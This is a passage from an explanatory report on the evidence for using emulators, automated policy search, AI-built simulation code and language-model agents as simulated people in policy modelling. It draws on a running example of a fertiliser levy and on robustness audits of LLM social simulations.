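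Published emulators can reproduce their original models very accurately. *MCMC Informed Neural Emulators for Uncertainty Quantification in Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes an emulator of FaIR, a simple climate model. The emulator predicts the range that should contain 90 per cent of FaIR's simulated temperatures, and on average 90.04 per cent fell inside it. It took 0.0006 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for 5,000 samples from FaIR. The accuracy figure compares the emulator only with FaIR, so it does not show how often temperatures on Earth would fall inside the predicted range.

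*GCMagicc v1* (2026) grouped 32 climate models into 13 families, withheld each family's future scenarios in turn, and tested whether an emulator trained on the rest could predict them. The paper presents the result as a measure of how well the emulator generalises to another family of models, not of how well it would predict the real world.

### Questions outside the trained range

The levy's demand equation shows how an emulator can fail. Suppose the "slow" model is the curve Q = Q₀ × (P / P₀)^(−0.4), and the emulator is a straight line that matches it exactly for price rises of zero and 20 per cent.

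| Rise in fertiliser price (invented) | Fall in use, original model | Fall in use, straight-line emulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 24% | 35% |
| 300% | 43% | 105% |

For price rises of up to 20 per cent, the emulator's error never exceeds about 0.2 percentage points. The error is 11 points when the price doubles, and at the largest rise the emulator predicts negative fertiliser purchases. Tests confined to price rises below 20 per cent would not reveal these failures.

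Neural networks are more flexible than a straight line, but they are also unreliable beyond their training data. The climate emulator in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) was trained on a low-emissions and a very-high-emissions scenario, along with historical and pre-industrial runs. Its developers tested it on two scenarios in between. They call it an interpolation algorithm and expect no skill from it beyond the training range.

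A request can also fall outside an emulator's training data even when each input is within the range the data covers. Fertiliser has tended to be expensive when natural gas was expensive. A levy could make fertiliser expensive while gas is cheap, and historical training data would contain few such cases.

*Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) measures this problem in a climate emulator that takes carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature as inputs. These are closely related in the historical data, so their separate effects are hard to learn. The researchers changed the design so that carbon dioxide acted through a route closer to the physical mechanism. The changed emulator performed about as well as the original on held-out data for 2012 to 2020. When carbon dioxide quadrupled abruptly, its error was 18.2 per cent lower than the original's.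 When carbon dioxide varied independently of sea temperature, the error on an aggregate index fell 31.8 per cent, from 0.1135 to 0.0775.

The ordinary held-out test would therefore have given little reason to prefer either design, although one was much worse for the "what if" questions that policy simulation is used to answer. *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) also found that causal structure helped. Its full model, trained only on pre-industrial data, did better than simplified versions when started from warmer conditions.

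Better design reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so the software needs a rule for declining requests. It can compare each request's inputs, individually and in combination, with the training runs and return no estimate if the nearest run is too far away. Analysts can then run the slow model for that case and add the result to the training set. They should still check whether any evidence supports the slow model in that case.

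### Automated policy search

If a model is fast enough, a program can use it to test thousands of policies and look for the best. In 2022 Zheng and colleagues published the AI Economist, which did this for income tax. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how simulated workers learned to maximise their own well-being after tax, while a simulated planner learned to set tax rates that maximised the well-being of society.

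Training was unstable because the workers were adapting to taxes that the planner kept changing. The designers kept the planner's choices varied so that workers learned to respond to a wide range of rates. The economist Emmanuel Saez had mathematically derived the best tax schedule for a simplified one-period economy, and the program found the same schedule to within statistical noise.

In the fuller version, high-skilled workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods. A model with a fixed rule for how people work would not have shown this. But a search can only find loopholes that exist in the simulated economy, and real tax codes contain many more.

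*LLM Economist* (2025) keeps the two levels but replaces the trained neural networks with language models. Each worker is an LLM agent whose prompt contains an invented biography. It receives its pre-tax income and chooses how much to work. Its score combines a language model's judgement of its satisfaction with the value of what it can consume, where each extra dollar is worth less than the last. The planner sets the tax policy first, and the workers respond. The language models at both levels learn "in context", using numerical scores from earlier attempts as feedback in later ones. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes a similar system that adjusts tax rates as simulated people respond.

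Language models allow such systems to represent motives that are hard to write as equations. But they also make the score harder to trust, because a search that maximises a language model's rating of satisfaction may find taxes that score well because of quirks in the model's ratings. Results for optimal taxation can be compared with mathematical solutions, but no such solutions exist for most policies that a government might want to search over, including the levy.

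### Why the best-looking option is overrated

Suppose 100 versions of a policy are equally good, and a model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 points. No single score is biased. The highest of the 100, however, will on average be about 25 points too high, because a search for the highest score is also a search for the luckiest error. The expected overstatement grows with the number of options:

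| Equally good options tested | Average overstatement of the top score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points |
| 100 | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 32 points |
| 10,000 | 39 points |

In reality some options are better than others, so picking the top-scoring one is still sensible. Suppose true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 10. The top score among 100 options will be about 35 points above the average, but the chosen option will really be only about 18 points above it. Ministers who expect the full 35 will be disappointed even if they have chosen well.

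An emulator can make this worse. A program that uses the straight-line emulator to search for the levy that cuts fertiliser use most will pick the largest levy allowed, where the emulator exaggerates most. Restricting the search to the range of levies the emulator was trained on prevents the worst errors.

To correct the remaining bias, analysts can run the slow model on the leading options with fresh random numbers and report only the new scores. This removes the effect of lucky random draws and the emulator's error. It doesn't remove any mistake in the slow model's equations, which would favour the same options again, so a differently built model is a better check where one exists. If the new scores are nearly equal, ministers can choose between the options on other grounds, such as simplicity.

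### Turning papers into simulation code

*The Policy Test Lab* (Buettner and Saremi, 2026), a paper supported by the Naval Postgraduate School, describes a tool that researchers at the US Acquisition Innovation Research Center are developing to turn a policymaker's question into a working simulation. A chat program drafts a scenario with search terms and a list of stakeholders. Other language-model programs look for published papers that contain suitable models, and when the user picks a paper, coding programs turn its model into Python. The traditional method starts with interviews of those affected and takes upwards of two years, but Buettner and Saremi still call it the gold standard and say their own tool is in its infancy. To limit costs, the tool doesn't accept papers of more than 50 pages, and it builds very simple versions of complex models.

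In a test of a prototype, language models recreated ERAM, an existing simulation of how US defence programmes obtain approval and funding. On a set of 500 programmes, 53.0 per cent succeeded in the original simulation and 48.9 per cent in the AI-written version. Average times were 843 and 859 days respectively, and costs grew by factors of 1.45 and 1.39.

Buettner and Saremi report an overall accuracy of 96.6 per cent. This equals 100 minus the average of the three listed differences, but the difference in success rates is in percentage points and the other two are relative. If all three are relative, the result is 95.4 per cent. More seriously, the language models chose distributions in an attempt to match the original's output, so some of the agreement is built in. The comparison also doesn't test a change of policy, and two models that give similar averages under the present rules can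 still predict different effects from a reform.

In *Unlocking the potential of past research*, Monks, Harper and Heather (2025) used generative AI to rebuild two published healthcare simulations from their descriptions in journal articles. They got both working but could replicate the reported results for only one, probably because the other article left out information about distributions. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reports that the rebuilds took 22 and 31 rounds of expert guidance.

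*VISA* (He, 2026) tries to prevent this kind of missing information with a format that describes an agent-based model in eight linked tables. A computer can check the tables against 19 rules before a language model writes any code. The paper reproduces two of three models by other people using this format. The third depended on proprietary software for movement and on unavailable data, though the tables did identify both obstacles.

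The clearest error rates come from physics and engineering. In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, Yang (2026) counted silent failures, in which code runs but gives a plausible wrong answer. The rate was 42 per cent across 134 cases without automated mathematical checks, and 1.5 per cent with them. On 72 problems submitted by outside scientists from their own research, the checks raised the success rate from 53 to 89 per cent. Yang works for a company. The checks also rely on properties that social models often lack, such as a provable bound on the error. The 42 per cent rate may therefore be more relevant to policy models, though nobody has measured how often they fail silently.

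Language models also differ in which parts of modelling they do well. BEAMS, a project at the University at Buffalo, tests AI tools that build system dynamics models. Some of its tests use made-up nouns so that a tool has to work from the description rather than remembered facts. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports that the tools were better at discussing models and at basic qualitative tasks than at causal reasoning or fixing quantitative errors. A tool with these skills might correctly encode a sentence about farmers buying less fertiliser, yet omit the feedback through crop prices because nobody mentioned it.

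### Operating existing models

A language model can also operate a model that economists have already built, without changing its equations. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), part of the agricultural research network CGIAR, has built such a system, RIAPA-AI, around its computable general equilibrium model of Kenya. The language model turns a question into numerical inputs for the user to confirm. The economic model then calculates the new equilibrium, and the language model drafts a report from the results. The whole process takes about two minutes.

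Mukashov, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic AI Assistant for Country-Level Economic Modeling*, compared the assistant with eight IFPRI modellers and with a general-purpose language model that had no economic model. Three senior economists graded the answers, and all three had to agree on each grade.

| Share of answers with full marks | Correctness | Depth and trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| RIAPA-AI | 100% of 76 | 100% of 72 |
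| Human modellers | 93.3% of 60 | 92.9% of 56 |
| Language model alone | 60.5% of 76 | 38.2% of 76 |

One scenario was a 20 per cent fall in cereal farming productivity. The language model alone predicted that rural households would suffer most. In the economic model, food prices rose, which cushioned rural households that sell crops, and the urban poor lost most. A language model's written prediction can be plausible and still omit an indirect effect like this one.

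There are several reasons to treat the 100 per cent figure with caution. Mukashov and colleagues helped to develop the system, and IFPRI had not put the paper through formal external review. With no failures in 76 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes error rates of up to almost 5 per cent. The difference in how often RIAPA-AI and the human modellers failed was not statistically significant (p = 0.125), and Mukashov and colleagues attribute the human errors to fatigue from doing ten simulations each. RIAPA-AI also wrote 10 to 12 pages per answer while the modellers wrote brief summaries, so the graders could probably tell them apart. Most importantly, the grades show whether the analysis made sense to economists, not whether Kenya's economy would behave as the model does.

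The scenarios were clearly specified shocks, mostly of 10 or 20 per cent, but real policy questions are vaguer. Davis, Jones-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing AI agents for agricultural policy*, report from a workshop that human advisers must work out a policymaker's intentions and constraints before answering. Mukashov and colleagues likewise write that professional economists must still oversee the choice of scenarios. The system is reaching users. Mbuthia (2026), in *KIPPRA and CGIAR policy innovations enhance policy modelling skills*, describes a two-day workshop in Nairobi in May 2026 that gave participants hands-on experience with it.

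In *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models for rapid, multi-scenario analysis*, Golden, Indelicato and colleagues (2026) use a language model to coordinate 16 models of oil, gas, shipping, water and other sectors. They applied the system to the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and the fastest versions could repeat the full analysis in under ten minutes. Analysts must approve the scenarios, the extracted inputs and the final synthesis. Every reported result comes from a model run and has a record of its origin.

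That record proved useful. For the mildest scenario, one model gave a fall in world GDP of 15.7 per cent, far more than any other model. The system flagged the figure, the analysts approved a re-run, and the new result was 0.157 per cent. The first figure is exactly 100 times the second, which suggests a confusion between percentages and fractions. In another scenario, four models showed the same 58.3 per cent rise in oil prices. Golden and colleagues warn against taking this agreement as confirmation, because one model had calculated the figure and the system had passed it to the others.

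The rule against the language model generating results is weaker than it sounds, because it still helps supply the inputs. It writes each scenario as a narrative and then extracts numbers from it. In the most extreme scenario, no water model ran, so the economic models were due to receive a water shock that the language model had extracted from its own narrative. Golden and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the bias in this step. Most of the 16 models were also simplified versions calibrated from the literature, and Golden and colleagues describe the numbers as order-of-magnitude readings.

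On present evidence, having a language model operate an established model seems safer than having it write a new one, because experts can examine an established model's equations once and reuse them. This is a judgement about where errors can enter, not a measured result. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* notes that no study has compared the two approaches on the same tasks.

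### Checking the code

Verification means checking that a model works as designed, and most of the methods are older than AI. They matter more when a language model writes the code, because the modeller may never have thought through each line. For this reason, *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) recommends that modellers walk through the code after every revision.

The easiest tests use cases with known answers. A levy of zero must change nothing, and the central values of the linear price-to-jobs chain must give a loss of 240 jobs. Such tests can catch errors like the one in an example from Yang. Without the automated checks, a program for reconstructing medical scans assumed that the measurements covered 360 degrees when they covered 180. It still produced an image, but with doubled edges.

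Units should be tested separately. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) points out that small errors in matching parameters can produce code that compiles but simulates the wrong thing. *AgriWorld* (2026) notes that in agriculture, a minor mistake in the period over which data are added up can invalidate a conclusion. Programmers can attach a unit to every variable and make the program stop when, for example, it tries to add tonnes of fertiliser to tonnes of nitrogen.

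Conservation tests check whether a model creates or loses quantities that should balance. In the levy model, the nitrogen farmers apply must equal the nitrogen that goes into crops, soil, air and water, and the levy farms pay must equal the government's receipts. *AMBER* (2026) describes checks of this kind on several versions of simple agent-based models. In an epidemic model, the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people must always add up to the population. One version began with everybody infected, which satisfies that rule. The checks also compared the number of people infected at the start with the number the user had set, and a test like this is needed to find such a mistake.

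Extreme inputs expose equations that work only in the middle of their range. If the price of fertiliser quadruples, fertiliser use should fall a long way but never below zero, a test the straight-line emulator fails. With no rain, little or no nitrate should wash off the fields. The results should be possible and move in the right direction, even if they aren't realistic.

The most demanding check is independent re-implementation, in which someone rewrites the model from its description without seeing the original program. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) explains that a replication usually can't reproduce the exact output of a model with random elements, so modellers have to compare the pattern of results over many runs. It also cites an attempt to replicate 18 agent-based models that at least partly succeeded for 15. According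 to He, discrepancies often come from details such as the order in which agents act. In the levy model, results could depend on whether farmers see their neighbours' choices before making their own.

Using AI for the second version takes little effort but introduces its own risks. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) found that letting an AI agent translate research code into Python often made the analysis possible to run, but that translation errors may change the numbers. Two programs that the same language model wrote from the same document could also contain the same misreading. A person can reduce that risk by writing even a small version by hand. The modelling method that William Rouse published in 2014, and that Buettner and Saremi reprint, has a similar safeguard. Modellers first build the model in established commercial software, then use that version to verify the custom code.

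## Language models as simulated people

The levy's demand equation reduces a farmer's behaviour to one number, e. An LLM agent can react to much more than the price, but its choices also depend on details of the prompt's wording and layout that few people would expect to matter.

### How a simulation runs

Suppose analysts want to simulate 1,000 farmers over ten years of the levy. They begin by giving each farmer a persona, a short profile covering, for example, the farm's size, crops and debts, and the farmer's attitude to regulation. The profiles can come from survey data, or a language model can write them.

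Each agent also needs a memory. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the program keeps a record of what each farmer has done and seen. Analysts choose whether the agent gets the whole record, the last few entries or a summary.

Each year the program combines the persona, the memory and the current situation into a prompt. The situation might include this year's prices, the levy and what the neighbours did last year. The prompt asks for an action in a fixed format, such as a percentage change in fertiliser use and a one-sentence reason. Since the reply is text, the program has to extract the number from it, and the analysts need a rule for replies that don't follow the format. In short:

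choice of farmer i in year t = LLM(persona of i, memory of i at t, situation at t)

Each farmer's choice then becomes part of what the neighbours see the following year, and agents may also exchange messages. The program adds up the choices into a total, such as tonnes of fertiliser, and passes it to the river model. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so analysts repeat the simulation with different random seeds, both with and without the levy.

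With 30 repeats, this example takes 600,000 requests to the language model, whereas the demand equation would run in a fraction of a second. The difference matters for global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the uncertain inputs together and may need thousands of runs.

### What it adds to hand-written rules

A 20 per cent levy has the same effect in the demand equation whatever ministers call it. LLM agents can react differently if it is called a "clean rivers charge" rather than a "tax on farming", or if ministers promise to return the revenue to farmers. They can also respond in ways that no programmer listed, such as stocking up on fertiliser the year before the levy starts.

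Some officials want simulations to represent people in more detail. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes work with a university's emergency planners, one of whom complained that their usual tabletop exercises assume a "blank human" with no identity or relationships.

The drawback is that nobody can inspect the rule. An analyst can change e from 0.4 to 0.6 and see what happens, but a language model has no single equivalent number. The agent's stated reason helps less than it seems to, because the model generates it as text in the same way as the choice, and a reason generated after the action cannot have produced it. Zeng, Brown and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models* that agents performed differently depending on whether the prompt asked for the reasoning before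 or after the action.

### Resemblance to real people

LLM agents could match people in their average answers, in the spread of those answers, in the differences between groups, or in how they respond when something changes. A policy simulation depends most on the response to change. For example, agents might report farmers' current fertiliser use perfectly and still get their response to a levy wrong.

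The emergency-planning study offers one recent comparison with real behaviour. In the final version of its simulation, about 13,000 people left a stadium after a graduation ceremony. According to one of the planners, this took about 20 minutes, as it did at the real event, and Li and colleagues report congestion in similar places. However, they had watched the real ceremony before building that version, and had added families because of what they saw. The agreement is therefore closer to a fit than a prediction. Hand-written rules also controlled how the agents walked, so the timing is only partly evidence about the language model.

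Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues as showing that language models can stand in for various groups of people, because the models' survey answers vary with demographic details much as real answers do. Such a result supports using agents to approximate existing opinions, but it provides little evidence of how the same people would act under a policy they have never experienced.

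Ashery and colleagues showed in 2025 that groups of agents can also develop shared conventions without being told to. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) raises the possibility that these conventions may reflect regularities in the models' training data rather than how human societies work.

Many evaluations test an agent's role-play or wording, which is easier than testing its behaviour. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, describe studies in which people or other language models rate how well an agent stays in character, or software measures how closely its wording resembles a reference text. An agent can do well on these tests and still make decisions in a way that no farmer would. Li and Tao also object to studies that present a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism, since readers cannot tell how much results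 vary between runs.

Agents may also vary less than the people they represent. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that current models fall back on stereotypes and remove the differences within demographic groups. This matters even when the average is right. Suppose a levy cuts fertiliser use by 8 per cent. Every farmer might cut by 8 per cent, or a fifth might cut by 40 per cent while the rest change nothing. If farms tend to close when they cut by more than 25 per cent, the levy would put a fifth of farms at risk in the second case but none in the first. A simulation in which every agent cuts by the average 8 per cent would not show that risk.

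Accuracy can also differ between groups. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that language models tend to stereotype subpopulations, and that more data may not solve the problem. Historical records of how a marginalised group behaved may partly reflect discriminatory policies, so a model that reproduces them can still wrongly predict how the group would behave if treated fairly.

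Predicting responses to a new policy is even harder. Like an emulator outside its training range, a language model has no examples of how farmers respond to a levy that no government has tried. Li and Tao note that even models with extra training on a target population may generalise poorly to unfamiliar conditions, which are what counterfactual simulations explore. They also warn against simulations that consist only of agents exchanging messages. In such a simulation, the levy would exist only as a sentence in the prompt. A better simulation would deduct the levy from each farm's budget and prevent the farmer from spending more than was left.

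Adding agents doesn't solve these problems. If one language model drives all 13,000 agents, they share its errors. Repeating the simulation with new random seeds shows how much chance affects the result. If a ministry presented a narrow range across seeds as the uncertainty about how real people would respond, that would be false precision.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma test

A simulation should also give roughly the same answer when researchers change details that ought to be irrelevant. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026). In each of ten rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

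Every persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. Only the format changed, which was a paragraph of prose, a descriptive bullet list or a table. The researchers ran each condition 30 times. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those with the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

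*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up, gives slightly different figures and more detail. In GPT-5.2, cooperation was 98.2 per cent with the prose persona and 23.0 per cent with the bullet list. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 62 to 88 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The table gives changes in cooperation between two agents, in percentage points.

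| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: prose or bullet list | 75.2 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 1.3 |
| Persona: largest gap between any two formats | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game: largest gap | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds: largest gap | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

\* Not statistically significant.

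DeepSeek's cooperation fell by 7.7 points when the persona was formatted as a table, though the model looks almost unaffected in the first row. A researcher who tried only two formats could have missed this drop.

The description of the game mattered less than the persona's format. In GPT-5.2, cooperation rose by 19 points when the instructions called the choices "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" instead of using the standard terms. This rewording is arguably not trivial, since people also respond to moral language. Presenting the history of past rounds as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics, mattered least. In the May study, most of these changes moved cooperation by less than 10 points and the average payoff by less than 0.2.

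Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the size of the problem. Ye and colleagues also matched single agents against simple programmed opponents, including one that always cooperates. Against that opponent, GPT-5.2 agents with the tabular persona earned 2.00 points per round more than those with the prose persona. Cooperating earns 3 points there and defecting earns 5, so the gap was as large as possible, and the prose agents must have cooperated almost every time while the tabular agents almost always defected. Yet in Ye and colleagues' follow-up, two tabular agents playing each other cooperated only about 1 percentage point less often than two prose agents.

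The bullet list showed the opposite pattern. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programmed opponents, and by 75 points when two agents played each other. The effect was also larger in Claude and Gemini when agents played each other, but in DeepSeek it fell from 10 points to 1.

These experiments did not include human players, so they don't show which format is most realistic. But 98 per cent and 23 per cent cannot both be right for the same kind of person in the same game. A modeller could sensibly start by picking the format that best matches known human data, but the match would then be partly a result of that choice, and the same format might not work for a different question.

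### The echo-chamber test

The May study also simulated 100 people on a social network discussing whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each agent had a fixed opinion on a five-point scale. In each of 15 rounds, about 30 per cent of the agents were active. An active agent saw recent posts from its direct contacts and could post, repost, reply or do nothing.

Ye and colleagues used two measures of an echo chamber. One is the share of reposts and replies that were between people on the same side. The other, stance assortativity, compares that share with what chance would produce. It is 0 for random mixing and 1 when people interact only with their own side.

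Changing who was connected to whom had a clear effect. When the starting network linked more like-minded people, assortativity rose from 0.142 to 0.287 and the same-side share rose from 46 to 54 per cent. The same-side share was 76 per cent when supporters of regulation held the best-connected positions and 69 per cent when opponents did. Real social networks differ in these ways, so a simulation ought to respond to them. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five slightly strengthened the echo chamber. Changing how many agents were active, or how many past rounds they remembered, had no significant effect in GPT-5.2.

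The October results for the same model reversed two of these findings. The number of active agents now mattered, changing assortativity by 0.068, and the number of posts no longer did. Ye and colleagues used stricter statistical tests in the follow-up, but these cannot fully explain the reversals, because the estimated effect of the extra posts also fell from 0.030 to 0.001. It seems that a design choice found harmless in one set of runs may matter in the next.

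The follow-up also changed the personas from bullet points to prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time, but they often replied to or reposted different people. Contact between opposing sides increased by about 5 percentage points, and assortativity fell by 0.194, a larger change than the 0.145 that the May study obtained by rewiring the network. A researcher studying how networks create echo chambers could therefore mistake an effect of persona formatting for an effect of the network. The effect was much smaller in Gemini, and the change in assortativity was not significant in the other two models.

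Because opinions never changed in either study, the results concern who talks to whom and not whether people become more extreme.

### The TRAILS audit scheme

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), of things to vary before believing a result. Eight of its 13 items are parts of the simulation's design:

- for individual agents: the language model, the persona's attributes, the way beliefs and reasoning work, and memory
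- for interaction: who can act and when, and how an intervention reaches the agents
- for the whole system: the network and institutions, and the size and mix of the population

The other five cover how the prompt expresses the same design: its format, order of instructions, wording, presentation of past events, and the sequence in which interactions start and end.

An accompanying audit card sets out the procedure. Researchers state their claim, list the changes they will test, and say whether each change is relevant to the claim. They choose the alternatives and the standard for success before looking at any results. They then report the size and uncertainty of each effect and label the claim robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

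For the levy, whether farmers can see their neighbours' harvests is a relevant condition. If the result depends on it, the ministry should say so and limit the claim accordingly. Whether the farmer's profile has bullet points is irrelevant, and a result that depends on it should not reach ministers. Some conditions are harder to classify. Ye and colleagues treat the number of posts each agent sees as irrelevant, but a social media regulator might well consider it a feature of the real platform.

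They expect more testing when more depends on the claim. A simulation used only to suggest ideas needs a modest audit, one used to explain a social pattern needs a stronger audit, and one used to evaluate a policy needs the strongest. They describe their own case studies as illustrations rather than exhaustive audits.

Ye and colleagues respond to the objection that every research method, including surveys and older agent-based models, is sensitive to the choices researchers make. They agree, but reply that other fields have developed standard tests for this sensitivity, which LLM simulations lack. This seems right, and the size of the persona effect strengthens the case for such tests.

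Another objection is that LLM agents are not human, so even a robust result can only suggest hypotheses. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers already use these simulations to test policies, and that a claim deserves more weight if it holds across different prompts and models, though less than evidence from people. That is true, but a stable result can still be wrong. If several language models learned the same stereotype of farmers from similar text, changing the model would not expose it. Ye and colleagues accept that claims about human behaviour need separate validation.

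The last objection is that testing these choices requires too many runs. Keeping four language models and changing each of the other 12 items once, with 30 runs per condition, would take 1,560 runs including the baseline, without testing any combinations of those changes. The proposed solution is to test the choices most likely to affect the claim and report which ones remain untested. This is practical, but the reversal in the echo-chamber results suggests that researchers may find it hard to predict which choices will affect the claim.

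### Planning an evacuation

Li and colleagues worked with the university's planners from May 2024 to August 2025. Their first prototype simulated 100 agents reacting to a lockdown announcement and spreading rumours online. The planners cared about misinformation but did not trust the results, because they had no record of private conversations in past emergencies to compare them with. The project then switched to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, an event everyone could watch.

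The next version, with 500 agents, had obvious gaps, which proved useful. One planner asked about people with disabilities who would need a ramp, and another pointed out that students would look for their families. The planners had not raised these details when listing their requirements, but did so after seeing a simulation that left them out.

In the final version, GPT-4.1 generated the agents' decisions and messages. The planners used the simulation to compare changes to an evacuation in severe weather. Moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference, but opening an exit in the north-west corner cut the time it took 80 per cent of people to leave by 23 per cent. A planner also suggested an exit behind the stage, but the team dropped the idea because it was less effective in the simulation.

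The planners adopted two of the three resulting proposals. They now train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones, and they use different procedures for different kinds of emergency. The third proposal, a new exit, went to a feasibility review. The planners had already used recordings of an earlier version of the simulation to train volunteers for the 2025 ceremony.

The simulation has affected practice, but nobody knows whether it has made anyone safer. The study compared it only with a routine departure, and people may behave differently during a bomb threat. The study also didn't compare the LLM agents with a conventional crowd model. A conventional model might have produced the most striking result, about the position of an exit, too. The families' regrouping and the responses to different announcements are probably stronger evidence for using a language model.

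### Testing a public message

Echo, from GovTech Singapore, is a simpler tool. An official pastes in a draft announcement, and several personas respond as different kinds of Singaporeans might. The personas draw on transcripts of real focus groups, which are a better basis than demographic labels alone.

The team ran a trial with a sample announcement of a $2 billion scheme to share the cost of raising low wages over three years. A small-business owner persona objected to costs and regulation, and clearer wording might answer that objection. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change once the three years ended, which is a question about the policy itself.

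Organising focus groups and analysing the results can take months, so a quick rehearsal has some value. GovTech describes the output as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants officials to use it to prepare better focus groups, not to hold fewer. Echo produces only reactions to an announcement, so it is not a full policy simulation. Its modest purpose also makes mistakes less harmful, since an official loses only a few minutes if a persona raises an objection that no citizen shares.

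### Simulating the government

LLM agents can also represent institutions. Land-use models have mostly treated policy as a fixed input, although real governments delay, respond to lobbying and change their minds. Zeng and colleagues connected a language model to CRAFTY, a simulation in which land users across Europe compete and change what they produce. The language model acted as a public body that used taxes to steer meat production towards a target.

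At each policy review, the agent received a history of its tax changes and of how far production had been from the target. It then chose one of 11 tax changes, from a large cut to a large increase. CRAFTY calculated how land users responded, and the cycle repeated. During prompt development, a human operator could reject a proposal and explain what was wrong with it.

Taxes chosen by all four types of LLM agent did better than no policy, but worse than taxes chosen by a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions so far. The agents tended to move in small steps, sometimes delayed action, and gave reasons that weighed the interests of different groups. Agents that could learn from experience came closest to the target.

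Neither benchmark was the record of a real government, so the comparison shows how well the agents hit a target, but not whether their caution and delay resemble those of a real ministry. The land users also came from a fast emulator of CRAFTY, which adds another approximation. The approach may still be useful for testing whether a policy would survive a government that keeps adjusting it. For the fertiliser levy, it could explore what happens if ministers raise the rate every time nitrate fails to fall within a year.

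### What role simulated people should have

Researchers disagree about whether LLM simulations of people should influence policy. Anthis and colleagues (2025) call LLM simulations a "promising research method" if researchers can manage problems such as bias and lack of diversity. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, which cites them as optimists, would restrict the simulations to uses where researchers can demonstrate that the method is valid.

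Li and colleagues are more specific. They think the simulations are most likely to be worthwhile when officials can observe a recurring baseline, control what they might change, and discuss the results in operational terms. Hospital staffing and transport disruption may qualify, but long-term climate adaptation probably does not. The levy only partly meets these conditions. Ministers control the rate, and fertiliser prices have risen before, but nobody has seen how farmers respond to this particular tax.

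Luo and colleagues argue that governments should not simulate people without their participation. They want the people affected to help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions about behaviour, rather than only comment on finished results, and to have a formal chance to contest the interpretation. They worry that even a provisional result can become an accepted baseline once it enters the official record. They also point out that accurate simulations have harmful uses, since an attacker could use a model that helps planners evacuate a crowd to find where to cause the most harm.

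The evacuation study supports their practical argument, because people outside the modelling team noticed the missing ramps and families. But those people were planners, not the students or relatives whom the agents represented. Luo and colleagues go too far when they treat any disagreement between the model and a community's account as a failure of the model. Farmers know things about their work that modellers don't, but they may also overestimate how much they would cut back, or have an interest in making the levy look more harmful than it is. A disagreement is a good reason to investigate, since either the model or the community's account could be wrong.

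For a decision like the levy, the evidence supports using LLM agents to suggest responses that the ministry has overlooked, and then asking real farmers about them. It does not support replacing the estimated demand elasticity with the agents' average answer. To justify that, the ministry would have to show that its agents could predict how farmers responded to price changes that were not described in the language model's training data.

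## Measuring how uncertain the answer is

Even with an estimated elasticity, the levy's chain from price to jobs gives a range of 16 to 960 lost jobs, with a central figure of 240. Ministers need to know how likely the values in that range are, and analysts need to know which of the chain's three uncertain numbers is most worth further research. Analysts can calculate both, but only for uncertainty they can describe with probabilities.

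### Kinds of uncertainty

*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about a number in the model, such as the elasticity. Analysts can represent it with a probability distribution, but when evidence is thin they have to use judgement to choose the distribution's shape.

*Data uncertainty* is doubt about the measurements behind those numbers. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, prepared for the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, Ferguson (2023) explains that recorded cases are only a fraction of infections, because some people have no symptoms and others don't get tested. Surveys that test people regardless of symptoms show how many infections the records miss. Analysts can put probabilities on the error if they have such a survey, but otherwise they are guessing.

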